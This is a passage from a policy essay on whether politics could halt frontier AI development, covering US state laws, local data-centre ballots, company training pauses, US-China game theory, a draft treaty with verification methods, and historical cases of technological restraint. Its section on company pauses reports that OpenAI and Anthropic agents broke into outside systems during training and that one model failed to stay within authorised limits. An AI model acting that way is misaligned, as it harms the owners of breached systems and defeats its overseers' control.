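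The California and New York laws don't let officials forbid a training run. California's comes closest, indirectly, by requiring a large developer to follow the safety plan it has published. If the plan commits the company to stop training when a model passes some danger level, the state can fine it for continuing. But the company writes the plan, and a cautious lawyer would advise it not to promise much. It can also change the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

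A judge could do more in a single case. California has asked for an injunction in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and a court that accepted the state's allegations might order the company to improve its containment before resuming certain training. The order would bind only OpenAI, and only while it remained in force.

A state could also ban large training runs within its borders, though companies would use data centres in another state. A ban on selling any model trained above a set limit, wherever the training took place, would have more effect. A partial precedent is California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023 even though farmers outside the state raised nearly all the pigs. AI developers would find it hard to give up California's customers. No state has yet tried this with frontier models, and a court might well see a difference between pork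 and software that a company runs from one place for the whole country.

Federal preemption threatens all these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. A presidential order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges one case at a time. Congress could override the state laws with a single act, perhaps in exchange for federal testing rules. The state laws bind every large developer that does business in those states, but so far they mainly require developers to disclose information.

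### Data centres as an indirect brake

Voters can slow the growth of computing power by refusing to let companies build data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, published after all 41 counts were in, gives the same result.

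Other reports differ mostly because they appeared early or counted different things. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least 33 wins out of 41 from partial returns, and its headline presents votes in individual towns and counties as votes by whole states. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures with five places yet to report, and Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* counted 43 wins out of 44.

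Voters took the restrictive side on 40 measures, but in some places they did so by rejecting a plan that favoured developers. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Over the year up to 13 November, voters took the restrictive side on 46 of 47 measures, with four more votes due in December, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add a review of large industrial projects.

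Many of these measures would barely affect a training run. The most common approach in the Midwest was a limit on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. If 10,000 H100 chips need about 10 megawatts, a site just under the limit could run 25,000 of them. They would take about 12 days to reach the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the Sanders and Casar bill. The limit would keep out the biggest new campuses, but companies could still link several smaller sites over a network.

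Some local measures would do even less to slow AI. A ten-year ban in Kansas covers only data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a developer might avoid it with a different cooling system. Other measures last only 180 days. State law also often protects projects that are already approved. Local limits therefore mostly affect capacity that would have opened years from now. Residents of Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion Amazon project, but Amazon had not planned to start building until 2028.

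Owners of existing data centres may even gain. A National Law Review article for developers and investors predicts that these owners will face less new competition and may charge higher rents. Start-ups that need computing power would pay more, while a large company that owns its data centres could keep training. The leading AI developers also rent much of their computing, so higher prices would hurt some of them too.

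State governments have had more trouble than towns imposing moratoria. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state politics. Fortune (2026) reports that New York legislators passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres. In Texas, Greg Abbott's pause did not stop every permit, and Gina Hinojosa, who beat him, had proposed her own moratorium, according to HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Ohio also elected a governor, Amy Acton, who supports a statewide moratorium. Real moratoria in Texas and Ohio would matter far more than 40 local votes, because both are among the places where the industry most wants to build.

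Companies could still build elsewhere. Pennsylvania offers faster approval to projects that meet its rules on the electricity grid, and OpenAI and its partners have announced a large site in Abu Dhabi. But moving takes time, and opposition is spreading too. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026, across 49 states. In the first three months of 2026, at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion were delayed or cancelled. These figures don't show how much computing power the opposition has prevented, because a delayed project may still open and a company can replace a cancelled one elsewhere.

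### What companies have stopped by themselves

Companies stopped more frontier training in 2026 than any government did. OpenAI and Anthropic paused several kinds of work after their agents broke into outside systems. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

| 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What followed |
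|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | Resumed after two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Paused for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Remaining training, testing and use with tools, for its most capable models | To resume once OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
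| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

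The September pause is the closest a leading developer has come to halting development, but its extent is uncertain. OpenAI's statement covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use". If "with tool-use" applies to training too, the company could have continued the first stage of building a new model, in which the model learns to predict text without using tools. Newspapers generally took the statement to mean that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

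Outsiders cannot easily tell how much public pressure contributed. Officials were investigating, and customers had reason to be nervous. But a developer whose agents escape during training also has a selfish reason to stop, since the next target might be its own network. Such motives could produce more short pauses after future accidents, but they give a company no reason to stop while training seems to be going well, which may be when a model is becoming dangerous.

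Some of the pressure came from inside AI companies. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV, and AI company employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Few people have the skills to advance frontier models, so a large group who refused to work on them could seriously disrupt a company's plans. But signing a letter demands much less of employees than refusing to work, and a company can replace a single researcher who resigns.

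On 12 September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, and Elon Musk of xAI said Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

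Anthropic had weakened its own commitment seven months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

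Amodei's essay may be an attempt to regain a reputation for caution without giving up much. But it is also consistent with the February change, since a company can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to stop together. Either way, the company dropped its pledge just as competition made it harder to keep, and nobody outside the company could prevent that, so the pledge was not a reliable substitute for law.

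A joint pause would be stronger, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. The Justice Department can, however, send companies a letter saying that it doesn't intend to challenge a proposed agreement, although state attorneys general and private parties could still sue. If the leading developers obtained such a letter and agreed to stop training, they could halt most frontier work in the United States within days. Any of them could leave the agreement at any time, and it would not cover their competitors in China.

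## Rival countries and an international agreement

A country that halts frontier AI development on its own loses ground to countries that continue, and it may gain little safety, because a superintelligence built abroad could still endanger it.

The loss depends on the size of the lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

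### When racing is the best choice

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to stop or to race for superintelligence. The scores below are invented. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it 20, so a race with even odds is worth 60 to each side. If both stop, each gets 70, because they avoid the cost and tension of a race. A's score comes first.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
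| A stops | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| A races | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

If country B stops, country A gets 100 by racing and 70 by stopping. If B races, A gets 60 by racing and 20 by stopping. A does better to race in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 60, although both would get 70 if they both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can put much trust in the other's promise to stop, because each gains by breaking its own.

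Now suppose both sides believe that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and that extinction is worth 0. Every score that involves a race falls by half.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 70, 70 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B stops, A now prefers to stop too (70 against 50), but if B races, A still prefers to race (30 against 10). The dilemma has become a stag hunt, like Carlsmith's race between two companies. With these scores, it becomes one when the believed risk passes 30 per cent, because at that point a 70 per cent chance of a victory worth 100 is no better than a shared halt worth 70.

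When the risk is above 30 per cent, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to stop. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and A thinks B will stop with probability *t*. Stopping is then worth 70*t* + 10(1 − *t*) to A, and racing is worth 50*t* + 30(1 − *t*). The two are equal when *t* is one half. The same calculation for other levels of risk gives these results.

| Believed chance that superintelligence is fatal | How sure A must be that B will stop |
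|---|---|
| 10% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 18% |
| 90% | 6% |

Rival countries need less trust in each other to halt frontier AI development if they have evidence that it is dangerous, and inspections can provide the trust they still need. Inspections alone would not bring about a halt if leaders thought the risk was low, because each country would want to keep racing even if it knew the other had stopped.

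Changing the assumptions can strengthen or weaken the case for a halt. A country that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning values a safe race at 92 instead of 60, and would reject even a perfectly enforced halt unless it put the risk above about 24 per cent. But racing may add to the risk, because developers in a hurry skip safety work. If one country working alone runs a 50 per cent risk, but a race between two raises it above 83 per cent, A does better to stop even if B carries on.

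The dispute is mostly about whether the country that won the race could control the AI it had built. If it could, a country that stopped alone would let a rival gain the advantage. If it probably couldn't, winning isn't worth racing for, but to stop the race both governments must believe this, and each must believe that the other does.

Leaders' public remarks suggest that neither side is close to that belief. Trump told Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi has said that AI should be "always under human control" and has called for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems. Xi's position is more cautious, but a leader who expects such measures to work can still want to win. Speeches are also a poor guide to what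 either man has heard in private.

The American and Chinese governments are behaving as if the first table described their situation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China has ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy under licence while it builds its own. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

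### What the draft treaty would require

MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 to show what two governments could sign if they came to fear superintelligence. Its compute thresholds and its limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips would apply to every member state. Any unauthorised training above those limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a developer's intent. Officials could approve exceptions for work such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

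The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. All its decisions would need consensus, and either country could veto the rulings of a technical body that handled the scheme's day-to-day running. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find its larger chip clusters, move them into declared buildings and submit a register of them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A company planning a medium-sized training run, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would submit its code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be in the building and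 give written permission before the run started.

Inspections would require an American company to show its methods to officials of its main rival country. The draft agreement would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data, but they would remember what they had read. The council would have to approve challenge inspections, which are searches of suspicious sites, by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a search on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep using their own satellites and intelligence services, and the other side would at least learn something from a blocked search.

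They expect most other countries to join under pressure from the two leaders, or in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. The treaty would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but China doesn't recognise Taiwan's government. The draft would copy an existing arrangement in which Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. States that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project in other ways, possibly by force.

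Governments would adopt the plan in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and ending with the full limits. This gradual approach suits governments that don't yet trust each other, but chips keep spreading and algorithms keep improving while diplomats negotiate.

### What inspectors could check, and how soon

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if both had strong reasons to cheat and ample money to do so. As of November 2024, they judged that verification was probably feasible even at short notice, though most of the methods they discuss would first need years of research.

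| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Possible immediately |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Many kinds of violation | Probably effective, with strong precedents |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | The groups are not training a model together | Needs small changes to existing technology |
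| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip | What the chip is computing | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Rerunning some of the declared work | The declaration is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Measuring power use from outside | Whether chips are training a model | Probably too easy to fool |

With the slow data links, inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but very slowly with everything else. The group could still serve customers, because a model answering a question only has to send a little text out of the building. But it would be of little use in a larger training run, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model.

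The optimistic conclusion assumes strong political will, meaning committed support from the main decision-makers. Governments with that commitment could open their data centres and use people where the technology was not ready, while others would have only the remote methods, which are the least mature. The estimates therefore describe what two frightened governments could do, and are much less informative about the present ones. MIRI published both this work and the draft treaty, and Scher worked on both.

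Arms control offers some evidence that rivals will accept intrusive checks. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged the locations of their declared weapons, agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

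MIRI's proposed inspections resemble the US-Soviet missile inspections in some ways, since people would again count objects at declared sites and watch for secret movements. But inspectors could count missiles without learning how they worked. Because an AI chip would be legal or illegal depending on what it computes, inspectors would have to look much more closely at commercial secrets. There are also millions of chips, and most belong to private companies rather than armed forces. START I took nine years to negotiate, with interruptions. The Soviet precedent makes resident inspectors in data centres seem less far-fetched, but it gives little reason to expect a quick agreement.

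### How an agreement would end

Governments are more likely to agree to a halt if they know how it can end. The MIRI draft would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in safety research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single, globally monitored development project. Governments could dispute whether any of these conditions had been met, and either China or the United States could veto lifting the limits.

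In work presented at a conference in July 2026, Finke examined eight sets of earlier agreements, including arms treaties and the Paris climate agreement. He found none with criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. Their terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

An AI treaty could have no end date, but then a fearful or impatient member might break it. A fixed term is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last months preparing to race again and lobbying against renewal. A panel of experts could decide when development was safe. Governments might reject its judgement, however, because some care most about extinction and others about unemployment.

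Finke proposes a halt for a fixed period. During that time, an organisation founded at the start would work out the conditions for safe development, which would apply once the halt ended. Members could then raise the training limit gradually instead of abandoning it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw on four months' notice.

He chose a four-month notice period because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the treaty suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members would need to be free to respond before it finished building. Four months is fairly short, in the lowest third of 86 international agreements other researchers had studied.

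A short notice period for withdrawal makes an agreement easier to join but protects the other members less. Under the MIRI draft, large data centres would stay open to run existing models, so a state that withdrew would still have its chips and could soon resume training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state that left might need a decade or more to rebuild, but then nobody could use today's AI.

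### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are discussing how to manage AI's dangers, not how to stop its development. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks.

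After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and promised another round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are.

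Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and to bar AI from launching major military operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi and President Biden had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, but little further cooperation followed. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue.

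The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the incident channel as an agreement in principle whose scope and operation are still unclear. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. The United States has no federal requirement yet that companies report such incidents. The channel could still prevent a disaster if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, because Washington would need a quick and credible way to say that it hadn't ordered an attack.

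The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Such controls are also an alternative to a treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and protected its models from theft, it might be able to slow its own AI development without China's agreement, at least for a while. But China has less reason to help enforce a halt if it sees the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

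Trump's public statements make a treaty seem unlikely. In Shenzhen, two months after he promised the United Nations to encourage superintelligence, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for international rules. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations, so he may accept rules negotiated with China alone. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

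The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their concerns to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The council can impose binding measures on states, but the United States and China can each veto them. It therefore could not replace an agreement between those two countries, though it could make one legally binding worldwide.

### What Europe and Britain can do

The European Union's AI Act is binding on any company that puts a frontier model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and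 report serious incidents.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many companies would rather change a model than lose European customers, and might not want to maintain a separate version for everyone else.

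But the Act regulates models on the market and generally leaves out research and development before release. A company could train a much larger model in Texas, use it only for its own research and probably have no obligations under the Act. The Commission could not order the company to stop training, though it could weaken the reason to train by making the finished model harder to sell.

Europe's strongest influence over AI training elsewhere may come from ASML's chipmaking machines. The Dutch government already requires licences to export them, and it could slow the supply of new AI chips worldwide by refusing those licences. Existing chips would keep working, however, and the United States would probably retaliate if the refusals hurt American companies.

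Britain has no comparable law. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which would tighten supervision without halting development. Britain has had more influence as a host. At its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They accepted no limits, but the declaration shows that they could acknowledge the danger jointly.

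### Inequality and surveillance

A lasting ban could also preserve the world's present inequalities. The United States and China would be able to veto everyone's technology and would decide who else joined the council. A poor country that hoped for better medicine or faster growth from more capable AI might have to wait decades. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty caused similar resentment by recognising five nuclear powers and asking all other countries to forgo nuclear weapons, which is partly why India refused to sign it.

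Supporters of the draft can reply that it would stop the leaders first, since they are training the frontier models. Poorer countries could keep using existing AI, and members would get access to infrastructure for permitted uses. Poorer countries might also do badly out of a race, since nothing obliges the winner to share. These replies are stronger for a short halt than for a long one. If ten more years of progress would have brought poor countries cheap and reliable medical care, access to old models is small compensation.

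The surveillance objection also grows stronger with time. Scher and colleagues admit that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that governments could monitor all those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their restrictions on research are meant to keep algorithms from reaching that point, so officials would watch a limited number of specialists instead of everyone. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint international control as safeguards. These might work reasonably well in a country with independent courts, but a government that already silences its scientists would have another excuse to watch them, with foreign approval.

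A fixed term like the one Finke recommends would ease both objections, because governments would have to justify renewing the agreement. But the states with the most power in the agreement would have the most say over renewal, and those same states would have an advantage to preserve.

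## Past cases in which politics restrained a technology

No government has yet halted frontier AI, so the best evidence on whether politics could do it comes from older technologies. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. In an online comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

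### What counts as restraint

Some of these cases were clear decisions to hold back. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built.

Other useful technologies arrived late, but they fit the definition badly because nobody decided to hold them back as dangerous. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, apparently because nobody thought of it until 1733. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas says early electric cars lost out because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, though weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

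Maas thinks the true number of cases may be much higher. People remember frightening new weapons and broken treaties more than weapons that nobody built. Some plans left no public record. When a state drops a project because of its risks, people may later assume that the technology would never have worked.

He is probably right, but secrecy also hides failures. The Soviet Union concealed a huge biological weapons programme for almost twenty years, and anyone counting cases in 1975 could have listed biological weapons as a success. The list is also no guide to how often restraint works, because nobody has a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

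Governments and companies found it easier to drop a technology when it needed years of work before it earned money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 Maas judged that these conditions were weaker or missing for AI, and did not claim that the record offers a reliable plan for it. Public dislike has since grown, but the other two conditions are still missing, because companies sell each model while they prepare the next, and several of them compete.

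### An airliner and a gas in spray cans

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the American government to developing a supersonic airliner, largely because Britain and France were already planning Concorde. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the project, reports that officials and the aircraft industry were generally convinced such planes were the inevitable next step in aviation.

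A plane that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as an explosion, or sonic boom. In 1964 the US government tested how much of this noise the public would accept by producing eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 per cent of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

Organised opposition appeared three years later, in March 1967, when the physicist William Shurcliff helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. He ran it from home in his spare time, and it grew to about 4,000 members. In 1969 one official review found that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the booms intolerable, and another, by outside experts, recommended that the government withdraw its support for the project. President Nixon went ahead anyway that September,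 saying that he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport", and Congress approved the money by a wide margin.

The mood changed within a year. The environment became an election issue in 1970, the budget was tight, and a new coalition of campaign groups recruited economists with views as different as those of Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith. In December 1970 the Senate refused further money for the SST by 52 votes to 41. The House followed in March 1971 by 215 to 204, and the Senate confirmed the decision by 51 to 46, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Nixon's administration tried to revive the project in May, seven years after the Oklahoma City tests, but the Senate rejected the attempt by 58 to 37 (The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971)).

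America's rivals kept developing supersonic airliners after the United States stopped. They built 20 Concordes and 17 Soviet Tu-144s, and both types needed huge subsidies, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other Ssts*. The United States lost little by stopping because the airliners turned out to be worth little, but a country that halts frontier AI development can't count on the same being true of AI.

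Stopping the airliner was also easier for Congress than stopping AI would be. The government was funding the plane, so opponents only needed one chamber to refuse the money, and a president cannot spend what Congress won't approve. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so development continues if Congress does nothing. *The Supersonic Transport* also concludes that legislators turned against the plane mainly because they had better uses for the money. AI companies already have paying customers, so a similar argument would persuade fewer people.

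Critics of the airliner had warned that its exhaust might damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a larger threat. They calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy ozone. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. But manufacturers kept finding other uses for the gases.

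In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The next year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, accepted the need for international limits after fighting regulation for years. It was in a good position to sell the replacements. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to phase them out.

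The Montreal Protocol gave countries strong reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders, developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and rich members later helped pay for the change. MIRI's draft AI treaty has similar incentives. However, DuPont could sell a refrigerant that did the same job as CFCs, while nobody can yet offer a safe substitute for what governments hope to gain from superintelligence.

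Developing countries could still legally make CFCs until 2010, and smugglers supplied customers elsewhere. After 2012 illegal production of one CFC resumed, much of it in eastern China, which scientists discovered from air samples. Many of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them back.

### Nuclear tests and the nuclear freeze

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo spread radioactive ash over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The Nuclear Museum calls the test the worst radiological disaster in American history. People around the world began to worry about fallout, and in May 1955 the Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals.

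From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years while they negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes how the talks stalled over verification because the Americans insisted on inspections and the Soviets resisted them. France tested its first bomb in February 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

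The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides and gave them a new reason to agree. The following July, negotiators gave up on a complete test ban and exempted underground tests. Outsiders could detect the tests that the treaty did ban from a distance, so the Soviets no longer had to admit inspectors, and the negotiators finished in 12 days (JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, more than nine years after the Castle Bravo test.

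After signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) lists 815 underground tests and 217 above ground by the United States, and 496 and 219 by the Soviet Union. Most of the underground tests came after the treaty. France and China never joined, and exploded dozens more bombs in the open air. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had alarmed the public, but the arms race continued. A law that kept AI agents from escaping during tests but let companies go on training larger models would be a similar compromise.

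The nuclear freeze movement tried to stop the arms race itself. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. Officials in the new Reagan administration soon frightened many Americans by talking about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. By April 1982, 74 per cent of Americans supported a freeze by both sides and 18 per cent opposed it, according to a poll cited in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. On 12 June that year, New York saw one of the largest protests in American history. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) puts attendance at between 750,000 and a million.

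Congress never turned this support into a binding freeze. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. That November voters approved the freeze in 25 of 28 state and local ballots. The House passed a resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but only after opponents had added a condition that the freeze would end if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. The resolution had no legal force, and in October the Senate set aside a similar measure by 58 votes to 40.

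Campaigners then asked Congress to stop funding testing and new missiles if the Soviet Union did the same. Some members who had voted for the vague resolution could not support this and still vote for the MX, a new long-range missile, so the freeze lost support. Reagan easily won re-election in 1984. The AI campaign in Irreplaceable, which is modeled on the freeze, could face the same problem when legislators have to choose between a popular slogan and an enforceable law.

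In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their land-based medium-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that the government hadn't listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that military strength had worked.

Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues the opposite after interviewing officials from the time. Reagan's security adviser Robert McFarlane told him that the White House considered the nuclear freeze campaign a serious threat to its weapons programme and to its prospects in the 1984 election. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and senators expected arms talks in return. Reagan linked his "zero option", an offer to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, to the protests there.

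Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks Wittner gives the nuclear freeze movement too much credit. The arms build-up continued "unabated", and the White House mostly treated the freeze as an electoral problem. It tried to split religious supporters from the rest by campaigning on abortion, and in 1983 Reagan responded to the public's fears with a plan for a missile shield in space. Peterson finds that the movement had lost much of its force before the 1984 campaign. *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of the historian William Knoblauch's book, reports that he neither says protest forced Reagan into arms control nor calls it ineffective.

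Wittner's interviews are good evidence that officials felt pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure produced the treaty. The movement peaked four years before the signing, and Gorbachev came to power in between. Both accounts may be partly right. One official told Wittner that the administration proposed the zero option expecting a Soviet refusal that would let it deploy its own missiles. When Gorbachev cleared the way for a deal in 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". Protest probably helped to produce an insincere offer, which the government couldn't easily withdraw once the Soviets were willing to accept it.

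### Gene splicing and biological weapons

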